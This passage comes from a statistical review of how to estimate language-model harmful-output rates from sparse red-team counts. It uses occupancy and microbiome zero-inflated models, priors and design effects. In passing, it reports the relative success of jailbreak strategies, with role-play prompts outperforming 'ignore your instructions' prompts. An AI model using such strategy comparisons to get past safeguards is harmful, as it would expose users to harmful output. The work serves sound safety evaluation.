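Ecologists have long used these models to estimate how many sites a species occupies when surveyors may miss it. A site corresponds to a category, a visit to an attempt, and a sighting to a hit. Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022), in *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, describe a two-step calculation that gives the same answer as maximum likelihood when all sites are equally likely to be occupied.

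In the red-team example, the first step estimates q, the common rate of the vulnerable categories, using only the 16 categories with hits, which average 1.44 hits each. Vulnerable categories with at least one hit average 20q/(1 − (1 − q)²⁰) hits, which equals 1.44 when q is 4.0%. The second step estimates the number of vulnerable categories. At a rate of 4.0%, 56% of them would show a hit in 20 attempts, so 16 categories with hits imply 16/0.56, or about 29, vulnerable ones. The model treats the other 71 as structural zeros.

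The categories with no hits therefore don't affect q, and the estimated share of structural zeros depends on how many hits the other 16 happened to have. If the category with five hits had had only two, the estimated share would fall from 71% to 59%.

It also depends on the vulnerable categories having the same rate. If their rates vary, those with high rates are over-represented among the categories with hits. The model then overestimates q, expects too few sampling zeros, and counts the surplus as structural. Hwang and colleagues prove that this error doesn't disappear as the number of sites grows. For Poisson counts they also give an approximation. If the expected number of hits per vulnerable unit has mean μ and variance σ², the model finds only about

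1 / (1 + σ² / (2(e^μ − 1 − μ)))

of the true vulnerable share. The beta-binomial fit to the example has μ = 0.23 and σ² = 0.225, and the formula gives 0.20. In other words, even if every category could fail, a zero-inflated Poisson model would report that about 80% of them could not. The moment fit above reported 81%.

Ecologists have disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, found that the equations used to fit these models often have several solutions, some with fitted probabilities of exactly zero or one, and that the estimates are unstable when data are sparse. When the chance of a sighting depended on how many animals a site had, the bias was about as large as if the analyst had ignored missed sightings. A reply, *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, attributes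 this result to a special scenario in which the species is virtually undetectable at some occupied sites and fairly easy to see at others. In other scenarios with substantial variation, it shows that the occupancy model clearly outperforms the naive one. The special scenario is close to the one red-teamers face, because a language model may fail one time in ten in some categories and one time in a million in others.

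Letting the rates vary helps if there are enough visits. In *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,000 surveys of singing birds, each covering 200 sites. With 20 visits per site, the zero-inflated binomial underestimated the occupied share by 3% on average, and the zero-inflated beta-binomial was off by less than 1%. But with two visits, the beta-binomial overestimated it by 28%. Individual errors were still large at 20 visits, with a standard deviation of 12%. The beta-binomial passed a goodness-of-fit test on every simulated survey, so a model can evidently fit the counts and still misestimate the share of zeros that are structural. These birds were much easier to detect than most language-model failures, so twenty attempts at a rare failure would provide far less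 information than twenty visits did in these surveys.

### Similar fits, different forecasts

The difference between a structural zero and a sampling zero matters in practice when someone makes many more attempts. If the tester made 1,000 attempts in each of the 100 categories, a beta-binomial fitted by moments would predict at least one hit in 59 categories, while a zero-inflated binomial fitted the same way would predict at least one hit in 19.

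The data favour the beta-binomial over the zero-inflated model, but too modestly to settle which is right. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed counts, and higher values are better. When both models are fitted by the method of moments, the beta-binomial's log-likelihood is 2.4 higher, which makes the counts about 11 times as probable under it. Fitting by maximum likelihood instead reduces the difference to 1.5, or a factor of between four and five. Both models have two parameters, so neither has the advantage of extra flexibility.

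These two models are not the only possibilities. The table adds three other distributions of failure rates, calculated for the same 100 categories.

| Distribution of failure rates | Share exactly zero | Log-likelihood | Clean categories expected in 20 attempts each | Categories with a hit expected in 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial, by moments | none | −58.05 | 85 | 59 |
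| Zero-inflated binomial, by moments | 81% | −60.42 | 86 | 19 |
| Beta-binomial, by maximum likelihood | none | −57.94 | 84 | 66 |
| Zero-inflated binomial, by maximum likelihood | 71% | −59.45 | 84 | 29 |
| Zero-inflated beta-binomial with α = 1 and β = 42 | 50% | −58.22 | 84 | 48 |
| Rate of 0.8% in 97.5% of categories, 15% in the rest | none | −57.72 | 83 | 100 |
| Best-fitting distribution of any shape | 53% | −57.06 | 84 | 47 |

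The zero-inflated beta-binomial reduces to the ordinary beta-binomial when π = 0, and that case fits these data best. But making half of all categories structural zeros lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.3, and making 71% of them structural, with one rate for the rest, lowers it by 1.5. An approximate 95% interval conventionally includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, so within this family the data are compatible with any share of structural zeros from none to more than 70%.

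The row with two rates is the most awkward for anyone hoping to find safe categories. It makes every category fail at least once in 125 attempts on average, and it fits slightly better than the beta-binomial. Under this distribution practically all 100 categories would yield a hit within 1,000 attempts. (Mixtures without an exact zero can also work as a general remedy. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data accounting for outliers* handles excess zeros by combining two beta-binomial distributions with different means.)

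The estimated failure rates of the clean categories agree much more closely. In the last five rows of the table they lie between 0.6% and 0.8%, close to the 0.7% found by hiding one attempt per category. Including structural zeros in the model therefore makes little difference to the average rate for categories with no hits, but it can affect the estimated chance of any failure over a thousand attempts more than anything else in the analysis.

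### What a fixed number of attempts can determine

With one attempt per category, the probability of a hit is the average failure rate, and nothing else about how failure rates vary across categories affects the data. If every category fails 1% of the time, about one category in a hundred will show a hit. The same happens if 1% of categories always fail and the rest never do, so testing more categories this way can't distinguish the two cases.

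*Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective* addresses this problem in occupational health, where each worker either has a condition or doesn't. The probability of the condition is ω · p, where ω is the share of workers exposed to the cause and p is the risk among the exposed. The data determine only this product. The paper separates the two by assuming beforehand that ω is below one half and p is above it, and it acknowledges that other assumptions would give other answers.

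Features of the units, such as the type of harm, can provide some of the missing information, but they don't always. *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) studies models with one regression for the structural zeros and another for the ordinary outcomes. If both regressions use the same features, the probability of a hit is a product of two logistic functions, and swapping the functions doesn't change the product. We then can't tell from the data which regression describes the impossible failures and which describes the rare ones.

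Two attempts per category provide more information than one. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping each of a large number of coins twice. If a quarter of the coins show two heads, a quarter two tails and half one of each, then nearly all of them must be fair, since any spread in their biases would produce more matching pairs. Two attempts determine the averages of p and p², the first two moments of the distribution, and 20 attempts determine the first 20.

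Two moments are not enough to separate structural zeros from low rates. Rhinehart and colleagues compare two landscapes in which surveyors visit each site twice. In the first, birds occupy 50% of the sites and surveyors detect them 80% of the time. In the second, birds occupy 80% of the sites, but detection rates vary widely, with many close to 0% or 100%. The shares of sites with zero, one and two detections are nearly the same, at 52%, 16% and 32% in the first landscape and 51%, 18% and 31% in the second. The zero-inflated binomial therefore gives similar occupancy estimates, 50% for the first and 52% for the second. Even with ten visits per site, it estimates occupancy in the second landscape at 64%, when the true figure is 80%.

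Harmful-output rates of 0 and 0.1% are nearly indistinguishable over 20 attempts, since a category with the higher rate still has a 98% chance of producing no harmful outputs. Over 1,000 attempts, the same category has a 63% chance of producing at least one. The chance that a category produces none in 1,000 attempts is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ across categories, where p is a category's harmful-output rate. This is the average of a polynomial of degree 1,000, and 20 attempts per category determine the averages only of polynomials up to degree 20, which constrain it little.

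Assuming a particular family of distributions removes the ambiguity in theory. Ye and Bickel (2021) explain in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* that the moments identify a beta prior, or a prior with K separate rates if there are at least 2K − 1 attempts per unit, so two unknown rates need three attempts. The zero-inflated binomial and the beta-binomial therefore each give a definite answer from the same counts, but those answers can be far apart because the models assume different families.

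Psychologists met the problem in the 1960s. Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability varies among people who have taken a short test, when each person's score is a noisy measure of their chance of answering correctly. One way to avoid assuming a family is to search all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 for the one that makes the observed counts most probable. For N units with t attempts each, this nonparametric maximum-likelihood prior is the distribution Q that maximises

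Σᵢ log ∫ C(t, Xᵢ) · p^(Xᵢ) · (1 − p)^(t − Xᵢ) dQ(p).

The integral is the probability of unit i's count if its rate comes from Q. For the red-team example, the Q that maximizes the likelihood puts 53% of categories at exactly zero, 46% at 1.9%, and 1% at 22%. However, the two-rate distribution in the table, with no rate below 0.8%, has a log-likelihood only 0.7 lower, and the estimate typically consists of a few isolated points even when the true distribution is smooth. The group at zero therefore does not establish that 53 of the failures are impossible.

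*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies how close this estimate comes to the true distribution. It measures closeness by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With enough units, the error of the nonparametric estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the error of the collection of raw proportions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, however many units there are. The nonparametric estimate is therefore better at describing the spread of rates. The paper also points out that many different distributions can produce exactly the same best fit.

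Tian and colleagues proved that, with t attempts per unit, every estimator has an expected error above 1/(4t) on some distribution, no matter how many units are tested. For 20 attempts this is 1.25 percentage points, slightly more than the average failure rate in the example. This is a worst-case bound, and distributions concentrated near zero may be easier to estimate. But the error is measured in earth mover's distance, which gives little weight to differences between small rates. Moving half of the categories from 0 to 0.1% changes the distribution by only 0.05 percentage points, yet it adds more than 30 categories with a hit over 1,000 attempts each. An estimate can therefore have a very small error by this measure and still be useless for deciding which failures are impossible.

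A Bayesian analysis can include outside knowledge about the share of structural zeros, but the answer will depend on it. *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling* (2021), which models how much ground a plant species covers, finds the two sources of zeros hard to separate. It suggests putting an informative prior on the probability of a structural zero, because an ecologist may know how unfavourable a place is. It also suggests comparing the results under different priors. A red-teamer would need a comparable reason to believe that some categories are impossible.

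### Can a failure rate be exactly zero?

There is a good argument that a zero-inflated model usually can't tell an impossible failure from a rare one. A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. In ordinary sampling without a cutoff, every token has a positive probability at every step. Every text up to the length limit therefore has a positive probability, including every text the judge would call harmful, so the failure rate is above zero, though it may be extremely small.

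Angell and colleagues' measurements illustrate how small harmful-output rates can be. To estimate rates too low for direct sampling, they drew responses from a version of each model altered to be less safe, then reweighted them by how likely the original model was to produce the same text. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, or one hit per 200 billion attempts on average. For Qwen2.5-7B the estimate was 0.0, which looks like a structural zero. But when they had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, one version had an estimated rate of 14%. Since a category contains many possible wordings, a rate of zero for one wording doesn't make the category's rate zero.

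The rate of harmful outputs can be exactly zero under some ways of testing. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, or always choose the most likely one, and either can rule out harmful responses to a given prompt. A program around the model may also block a certain kind of output entirely. Even where the true rate is positive, treating it as zero can be a reasonable approximation. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per query and saw no harmful response to 73% of their queries from Phi-4, or to 82% from Olmo-3-7B. A zero-inflated model, which treats some queries as having a rate of exactly zero, may describe such data well enough for someone planning a few thousand attempts.

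The approximation is safe only up to some number of attempts, and we may not be able to determine that number from the counts. For example, if we change the hit rate of the structural zeros from 0 to 0.1% in the zero-inflated binomial fitted by moments, the fit improves slightly, with the log-likelihood rising by 0.8. But the predicted number of categories with a hit in 1,000 attempts rises from 19 to 70.

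A tester who calls a category a structural zero should therefore state how many attempts the label is meant to cover and what evidence supports it besides a count of zero. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 1% over 1,000 attempts, which most testers could ignore, but over a million attempts one is almost certain.

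## How are mixture models for sparse counts built and tested on microbiome data?

Microbiome researchers count bacteria in the human gut and elsewhere in the body, and most of their counts are zero. Like red-teamers, they want to know which zeros mean that something is absent and what underlying rates produced the small counts. They have far more data, though, and have spent years building models for it. No published study seems to fit such a model to red-team counts, so the microbiome work is indirect evidence about red-teaming.

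Distance-based classification using mixture distributions (DCMD) combines a group at zero with a flexible prior for the positive rates, and uses the result to tell diseased samples from healthy ones (Shestopaloff, Dong and colleagues, 2021).

### Samples, reads and depth

A laboratory takes a sample, such as stool or a piece of tissue, and sequences many copies of a gene that all bacteria carry. Software sorts the resulting sequences, called reads, into bacterial types by similarity. The data are a table with a row for each sample and a column for each type, where each entry is the number of reads of that type in that sample. *Methodological Considerations in Longitudinal Analyses of Microbiome Data*, a review, reports that 70 to 90 percent of the counts are zero. Most of the other counts are small, but a few are very large.

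Samples vary in depth, which is their total number of reads. A bacterium has ten times as many chances to appear in 20,000 reads as in 2,000, so a zero from the deeper sample is stronger evidence that the bacterium is rare or absent. DCMD models one bacterial type at a time, so a sample corresponds to a red-team category, its depth to the number of attempts, and a read of the chosen type to a hit. An important difference is that samples usually have thousands of reads, while a red-team category may have 20 attempts.

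### How DCMD builds its prior

In sample i, nᵢ is the number of reads of the chosen type, and tᵢ is the sample's depth divided by the average depth. Each sample has its own rate rᵢ, the count expected at average depth. Given rᵢ, nᵢ follows a Poisson distribution with mean rᵢtᵢ.

The prior for the rates is a mixture of a group whose rate is exactly zero, a series of gamma distributions, and a group for all counts above a cutoff at the 85th percentile, where the data are too thin to model in detail. A Gamma(α, β) distribution has a density proportional to r^(α−1) · e^(−βr) and a mean of α/β.

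Shestopaloff and colleagues choose the gamma distributions in advance. For low rates they use Gamma(1, 1), Gamma(2, 1) and so on up to Gamma(8, 1). These are natural choices because Gamma(x + 1, 1) is the posterior for a Poisson rate after a count of x, when all rates start out equally likely. They add Gamma(1, 2), which puts more weight near zero, and space further gammas evenly on a logarithmic scale up to the cutoff.

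If a sample's rate comes from component m, averaging the Poisson over that gamma gives the probability of a count of x, which is negative binomial:

P(x | m) = [Γ(x + α)/(x! · Γ(α))] · (β/(t + β))^α · (t/(t + β))ˣ,

where Γ is the gamma function. Only the weights of the components remain to be estimated. Let yₓ be the number of samples with a count of x, I the number of samples, and pₓₘ the probability of x under component m, averaged over the samples' depths. The fit chooses the weights wₘ that minimise

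Σₓ (yₓ − I · Σₘ wₘpₓₘ)²,

with no weight below zero and a total of one. In other words, it matches the predicted number of zeros, ones, twos and so on to the observed numbers.

Shestopaloff and colleagues say that also fitting the gammas to sparse data biases the estimated share of structural zeros and gives a poor fit to the low counts. They add that the usual algorithm for doing so is slow and often stops at a solution that is only locally best. Fixed gammas avoid these problems, but the answer then depends on which gammas the analyst chose.

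To reduce that dependence, they fit five models. The largest includes all the gammas, and the others progressively drop the lowest ones, starting with Gamma(1, 2). They then bootstrap the data, resampling it with replacement many times, and record how often each model comes closest to the observed counts. If a model is closest 30% of the time, its weights make up 30% of the final average. Yang and Xu (2020), in *Clustering on Human Microbiome Sequencing Data*, use the same mixture and bootstrap to group unlabeled samples.

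### From the prior to a single sample

This is empirical Bayes in structure, since the prior comes from the pooled counts. The prior can take many more shapes than in the beta-binomial model, including one with a spike at zero and several humps.

A small case shows how it works. Suppose the fitted prior puts a weight of 0.4 on zero, 0.3 on Gamma(1, 1) and 0.3 on Gamma(3, 1), and a sample of average depth has a count of 0. The three components give that count probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.125. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.4, 0.15 and 0.0375, so the components' new shares are 68%, 26% and 6%. Within a gamma component, a count of x at average depth changes the mean rate from α/β to (α + x)/(β + 1), which here is 0.5 for the first gamma and 1.5 for the second. The posterior mean is

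0.68 × 0 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1.5 ≈ 0.22.

A count of 1 rules out the component at zero. The gammas then have shares of 57% and 43% and updated means of 1 and 2, so the posterior mean is 1.43. This is higher than both the count and the prior mean of 1.2. That can't happen in a beta-binomial model, where the posterior mean always lies between the raw proportion and the prior mean. Here a single read places the sample in the nonzero group, whose average rate is 2, and the estimate shrinks towards that average. Larger counts still move down. A count of 5, for example, gives 3.84.

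Sequencing depth affects the estimated rate most when the count is 0. With the same prior, a count of 0 gives a posterior mean rate of 0.45 at half the average depth and 0.09 at twice the average.

DCMD updates only the shares of the components and leaves each gamma unchanged, which would give mean rates of 0.45 for a count of 0 and 1.86 for a count of 1, instead of the 0.22 and 1.43 from the full calculation. That may be enough to sort samples into classes, but a tester who wanted failure rates would need to update the gammas too.

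We can also fit this kind of prior to the earlier example of 100 red-team categories, 84 of them without a hit, with 20 attempts per category. If we leave out the high-count group, whose cutoff would fall at a single hit, least squares with the full set of gammas puts 51% of categories at exactly zero and 49% in Gamma(1, 2). After a full update, the estimated failure rates are 0.66% for a category with no hits, 3.3% for one hit, 5% for two and 10% for five. The first three are close to the beta-binomial estimates. The estimate for five hits is lower than in either beta-binomial fit, because one category in a hundred hardly affects a sum of squared differences.

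The 51% estimate at zero is unreliable because it depends on which gammas are in the set. It rises to 66% without Gamma(1, 2), and to 77% if we also drop Gamma(1, 1). Even the full set can produce structural zeros where there are none. Suppose every category could fail, and the expected number of hits in 20 attempts followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25, about the average in the example. Even with unlimited categories, the fit would put 37% of them at exactly zero, because none of the gammas has enough weight near zero to describe such low rates. Shestopaloff and colleagues mention that an analyst could add Gamma(1, 3) or others like it. That would reduce the error here, but the same problem would recur at lower rates.

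### Telling diseased samples from healthy ones

Once every sample has its own distribution, DCMD measures how far apart two samples are. One of its two distances compares the probabilities of each possible count,

Σₓ [Pᵢ(x) − Pⱼ(x)]²,

and treats a structural zero as a separate outcome from an ordinary zero. The other compares the cumulative distributions of the rates. In both cases the total distance is the sum over all bacterial types.

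With the prior from the small case above, the first distance is 0.55 between counts of 0 and 1, but only 0.005 between counts of 1 and 2. The squared difference between the counts would be the same for both pairs. DCMD therefore puts heavy weight on whether a bacterium is present at all, which is useful if diseased and healthy people differ mainly in which bacteria they carry.

To classify a new sample, the version that Shestopaloff and colleagues call k-means averages the distributions within each class of the training data and assigns the sample to the class with the nearest average. The nearest-neighbour version gives the sample the most common label among the k closest training samples.

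They tested both on simulated data with 25 bacterial types and 800 samples, split evenly between two classes, and repeated each scenario 100 times. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Scenario | Zeros in the two classes | DCMD with k-means | Best machine-learning method | k-means on relative abundances |
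|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few zeros, weak signal | 32% and 26% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Few zeros, strong signal | 33% and 14% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Many zeros, weak signal | 84% and 74% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Many zeros, strong signal | 84% and 56% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

(DCMD and plain k-means each had two distances to choose from, and the table shows the better one.)

The comparison with plain k-means is the most informative because the classifier is the same and only the treatment of the counts differs. Replacing relative abundances, which are raw proportions, with fitted distributions raised the score by 0.08 to 0.16. DCMD's lead over machine-learning methods such as random forests and gradient boosting was much smaller. The mixture also did not help every classifier. With few zeros and a weak signal, nearest neighbours scored 0.66 on raw proportions and 0.59 on DCMD's distributions.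 The simulated counts were Poisson with rates drawn from a mixture, as DCMD assumes, so DCMD had an advantage that it might not have on real data.

DCMD's lead mostly disappeared on real data. One dataset had 172 samples of colorectal tumours and the healthy tissue next to them. DCMD classified 67% of these correctly, the same as an older distance-based method, and the best machine-learning method, a support vector machine, got 66%. The other dataset had 140 tissue samples from people with and without Crohn's disease. DCMD classified 73% of those correctly, and the two best other methods got 74%. One percentage point is only one or two samples in either dataset, so these results are too close to rank the leading methods.

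The cancer comparison was also uneven. Shestopaloff and colleagues screened the bacterial types for the distance-based methods, including DCMD, and kept an average of 42 that differed between tumour and healthy tissue in the training data. The machine-learning methods used all 149. When they used the screened types too, all of them improved except gradient boosting.

None of this measures how well DCMD estimates rates. A classifier can separate the classes even when its rates are badly wrong, if the errors are similar for every sample. The simulation generated a true rate for each sample, but the published results don't compare these rates with estimates.

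### Recovering the true abundances

*BMDD* (Zhou, Chen and Zhang, 2025) compares estimates with known truth. Its method uses empirical Bayes but has no separate group of bacterial types whose true share is exactly zero. It models each type's abundance as a mixture of two gamma distributions, one of which can lie so close to zero that it produces almost only zero counts. The posterior mean estimates the type's share of the sample. The paper compares this method with raw proportions, three simple ways of replacing zeros with small numbers, and several more elaborate models.

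BMDD was the most accurate method on 12 of 15 error measures when the data were simulated from its own model, with 80 samples and 100 bacterial types. It also did well on data simulated from other distributions with correlations between bacteria, though SAVER was slightly better on log-normal data. Some of the elaborate methods were often less accurate than the simple ones.

The advantage nearly disappeared in four simulations that used real datasets as templates, where BMDD and SAVER performed about as well as the simple methods, with BMDD slightly ahead. Zhou and colleagues explain that their method of generating the data kept the observed proportions close to the true ones, so there was little error to remove. Shrinkage helps little in such cases, but raw proportions from 20 attempts per category are rarely that accurate.

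Zhou and colleagues also found that borrowing information can create false differences between groups. SAVER estimates the abundance of one bacterial type partly from the other types in the same sample. When they used its estimates to look for bacteria that differ between sick and healthy people, they often got too many false positives. They suspect that real differences in some bacteria had distorted the estimates for others, which they call "information diffusion". Something similar could happen to a red-teamer who shrinks two models' rates separately, each towards its own average. If one model is much worse in a few categories, its average rises, so it looks worse even in categories where the two models are equally safe.

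### Is the group at zero necessary?

BMDD works without exact zeros, and microbiome researchers disagree about whether models need them. *Modeling Sparse Data Using MLE with Applications to Microbiome Data* (2021) gives a rough idea of what exact zeros add by counting how many of 229 bacterial types each of several distributions fits adequately. The hurdle version in the table models all zeros separately from the positive counts.

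| Distribution | Types it fits alone | With a group at zero | As a hurdle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 23 | 25 | 56 |
| Beta-binomial | 76 | 89 | 92 |
| Beta negative binomial | 60 | 110 | 121 |

The beta-binomial fits 53 more types than the negative binomial, while adding a group at zero to the beta-binomial raises its total by only 13. For those two distributions, the choice of distribution matters much more than the extra zeros. Adding a group at zero to the beta negative binomial nearly doubles the number of types it fits, but the resulting model still fails for more than half of the types.

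The strongest result in favour of modelling structural zeros comes from clustering. Korsurat and Koslovsky (2025), in *A Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Model for Clustering Zero-Inflated Microbiome Data*, simulated samples from known groups and measured how well different models recovered those groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With 51% zeros, their model scored 0.84, and the same model without structural zeros scored 0.00. Some loss was to be expected, because they had put structural zeros into the simulated data. Deek and Li (2021), in *A Zero-Inflated Latent Dirichlet Allocation Model for Microbiome Studies*, found that their zero-inflated model reproduced small counts better than the ordinary version, but this comparison also favoured the zero-inflated model, because the data were simulated from it.

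Korsurat and Koslovsky also analysed real gut samples from 221 patients with diarrhoeal disease and 82 healthy people. Their model found two main groups, one of which consisted almost entirely of patients (132 of 136). Without structural zeros, it found no groups. However, the groups evidently depended heavily on the prior for structural zeros. The original prior set the expected share of counts from bacteria that could have appeared at half. When Korsurat and Koslovsky lowered this to a fifth, agreement between the new and original groups was only 0.48 on the same scale.

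Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A joint mixture Tobit method with latent microbial abundance*, offer evidence that depends less on simulated structural zeros. Their model tests whether a bacterium is linked to a disease. A zero in the model means either that the bacterium is absent or that its abundance is below a detection limit. To check the false-positive rate, they resampled real data from studies of colorectal cancer and inflammatory bowel disease and randomly assigned the samples to two groups, so that any link would be spurious. A test at the 5% level should then find a link 5% of the time. Their model's average false-positive rate was between 4.5% and 5.9%, compared with 13% to 18% for a version that treated every zero as an abundance below the limit.

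The group at zero clearly helped that model. But two ordinary logistic regressions that replaced zeros with a small positive number also kept false alarms between about 4% and 5%. With 200 samples, however, the better of the two found only about half of the real differences or fewer, while the model of Deng and colleagues found between 76% and 82%. That gain comes from the whole model, including its treatment of low abundances, so we can't credit it to the structural zeros alone.

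Detection limits have no obvious counterpart in red-teaming. *A zero-inflated beta mixture model for marginal mediation analysis*, a recent microbiome paper, assumes that a bacterium is never detected when its relative abundance times the sequencing depth is below one. A red-team category with a 1% failure rate would fall below that limit in 20 attempts, yet it would produce at least one hit 18% of the time. The term "structural zero" also varies in meaning. *ZILA-SRM*, which reconstructs bacterial strains, uses it both for strains that are effectively absent and for strains hidden by technical problems, so such a zero doesn't establish whether the strain is present. The nearest equivalent in red-teaming might be a harmful response that the judge consistently misses.

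Some researchers think the special treatment of zeros is a mistake. *Ensuring That Fundamentals of Quantitative Microbiology Are Reflected in Microbial Diversity Analyses* argues that analysts often suspect a zero is an error but accept a count of two without question, though both are random counts. *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* treats all zeros in sequencing data as sampling zeros, on the assumption that a bacterium found in one sample could turn up in any other at infinite sequencing depth. This choice is also practical, because the logarithmic methods the paper recommends have no general way to handle true absence.

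Wang, Mao and Ma (2026) make this case most fully in *A Tree‐Based Model for Addressing Sparsity and Taxa Covariance*, arguing that apparent zero inflation often comes from a model that allows too little variation between samples. Silverman, Roche and colleagues (2020) share this view in *Naught all zeros in sequence count data are the same*. Wang, Mao and Ma add that an unnecessary group at zero can distort the meaning of the rest of the model, because some low rates are assigned to the wrong part of it.

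Their own model arranges the bacteria on an evolutionary tree. At each fork, a binomial distribution divides the reads between the two branches, and the log-odds of the split vary between samples and are correlated across forks. To test the model, they fitted it to 189 samples from people with inflammatory bowel disease, generated artificial data from the fit, and compared the share of zeros for each bacterial type with the real data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.106 for their model and 0.333 for the Dirichlet-multinomial, which extends the beta-binomial to many types and has a single parameter for the variation between samples. Neither model has a separate component for extra zeros. A log-normal model with flexible correlations did about as well as theirs, at 0.111.

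So flexible variation can produce roughly the right number of zeros without structural zeros. However, Wang and colleagues did not include a zero-inflated model in that comparison, and they kept only the 75 most abundant of 27,774 types, which removed the rarest bacteria, where true absence is most plausible. Their result may also be compatible with the evidence for zero inflation. The model that found no groups in Korsurat and Koslovsky's real samples was a Dirichlet-multinomial, which reproduced the zeros worst in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Adding a group at zero may have helped that model by supplying variation that a more flexible model would already have had.

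## Do red-team counts meet the models' assumptions?

The binomial distribution assumes a fixed number of independent attempts, and using it for harmful responses also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Shrinkage adds the assumption that the categories can share a prior. Red-team tests often violate these assumptions. Some violations hurt only the shrunken estimate, while others also hurt the raw proportion. Pooling can't correct an error that affects every category.

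### Can the categories share a prior?

Categories are exchangeable if a tester who has not yet seen the counts has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. The rates may still differ a great deal. Unlike raw proportions, shrunken estimates rely on the assumption that categories are exchangeable. If a tester already knows that fraud prompts cause failures more often than most, pulling the estimated fraud rate towards the common average will usually make it too low.

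The best evidence on how much rates vary comes from people attacking models by hand. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave 363 attack scenarios to four commercial models, in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Two panels of nine native speakers rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success. The researchers used a mixed model, a regression that gives each prompt and each rater its own random shift. For attack success, the prompt shifts had a standard deviation of 1.74 in log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p. A shift of one standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the odds of success by 5.7. If a typical prompt worked 5% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation below it would work 0.9% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation above it would work 23% of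 the time. Ford and colleagues report that the choice of prompt explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

A shared prior can describe wide variation, and categories should vary less than single prompts because a category's rate is an average over many prompts. But if the tester could have predicted the variation, the categories are not exchangeable, as a shared prior assumes they are. In the same study, role-play prompts had 3.1 times the odds of success of the reference strategy, while prompts telling the model to ignore its instructions had 0.41 times. A tester could therefore predict a difference between a category that consists mostly of role-play and one that consists mostly of "ignore your instructions" prompts.

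One remedy is to sort the categories into groups and fit a separate prior to each. This costs precision, because each prior then rests on fewer hits, and a group without any hits gives no usable prior at all. It is more economical to shrink each category towards its own prediction, as suggested earlier. A regression can supply the prediction by letting the prior mean μᵢ of category i depend on a feature zᵢ, such as the share of role-play prompts,

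ln(μᵢ/(1 − μᵢ)) = b₀ + b₁zᵢ,

while all the categories share the same α + β. Suppose the regression gives one category a prior mean of 0.5% and another 5%, and α + β stays at the 19.17 fitted earlier. One hit in 20 attempts then gives an estimate of 2.8% in the first category and 5.0% in the second. The tester has to choose the groups or features without looking at the hits. Putting all the categories with hits into one group would give that group a high average and undo most of the shrinkage.

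Results for an older model can also serve as a feature, but not as the prior mean without adjustment. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had tested the same English scenarios on the previous generation of models. Between the two generations, the English success rate fell from 62% to 51% for the Pixtral models and stayed at about 11% for Claude Sonnet. Features can also interact. Role-play lost much of its advantage in Spanish, so a regression with separate effects for language and strategy but no interaction term would overestimate the success rate of Spanish role-play.

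### Rewording is not a new attempt

Testers often fill a category by rewording a few attacks that look promising. If an attack fails, its paraphrases will probably fail too, so they provide less information than new attacks would. Suppose m attempts share one attack (m now stands for this number and not for the prior mean), each result has variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². For independent attempts it would be mσ², so dependence multiplies the variance by

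1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

The effect can be large even when ρ looks small. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In red-teaming, if the prompts' shifts are normally distributed, the prompt variation in Ford and colleagues' data implies a correlation between two attempts with the same prompt of about 0.31 when the average success rate is 25%, and about 0.08 when it is 1%. With five attempts per prompt, the design effects would be 2.3 and 1.3.

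The raw proportion remains unbiased, but it is less precise than it looks. If 20 attempts consist of four attacks with five wordings each, and the wordings always succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much information as four independent attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit rises from 14% to 53%. Real paraphrases don't always succeed or fail together. In Angell and colleagues' tests, rewording a request could raise its estimated rate from zero to 14%.

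Dependence affects the shrunken estimate differently, because it can make the model shrink too little. In the example with 100 categories, the counts varied 1.94 times as much as a single shared rate would allow, and the beta-binomial model attributed the excess to differences between categories. But four attacks with five wordings each and a correlation of 0.235 within each attack would give the same factor even if every category had the same failure rate. The correct estimate for every category would then be 1.15%, yet the model would still give 3.1% to a category with one hit.

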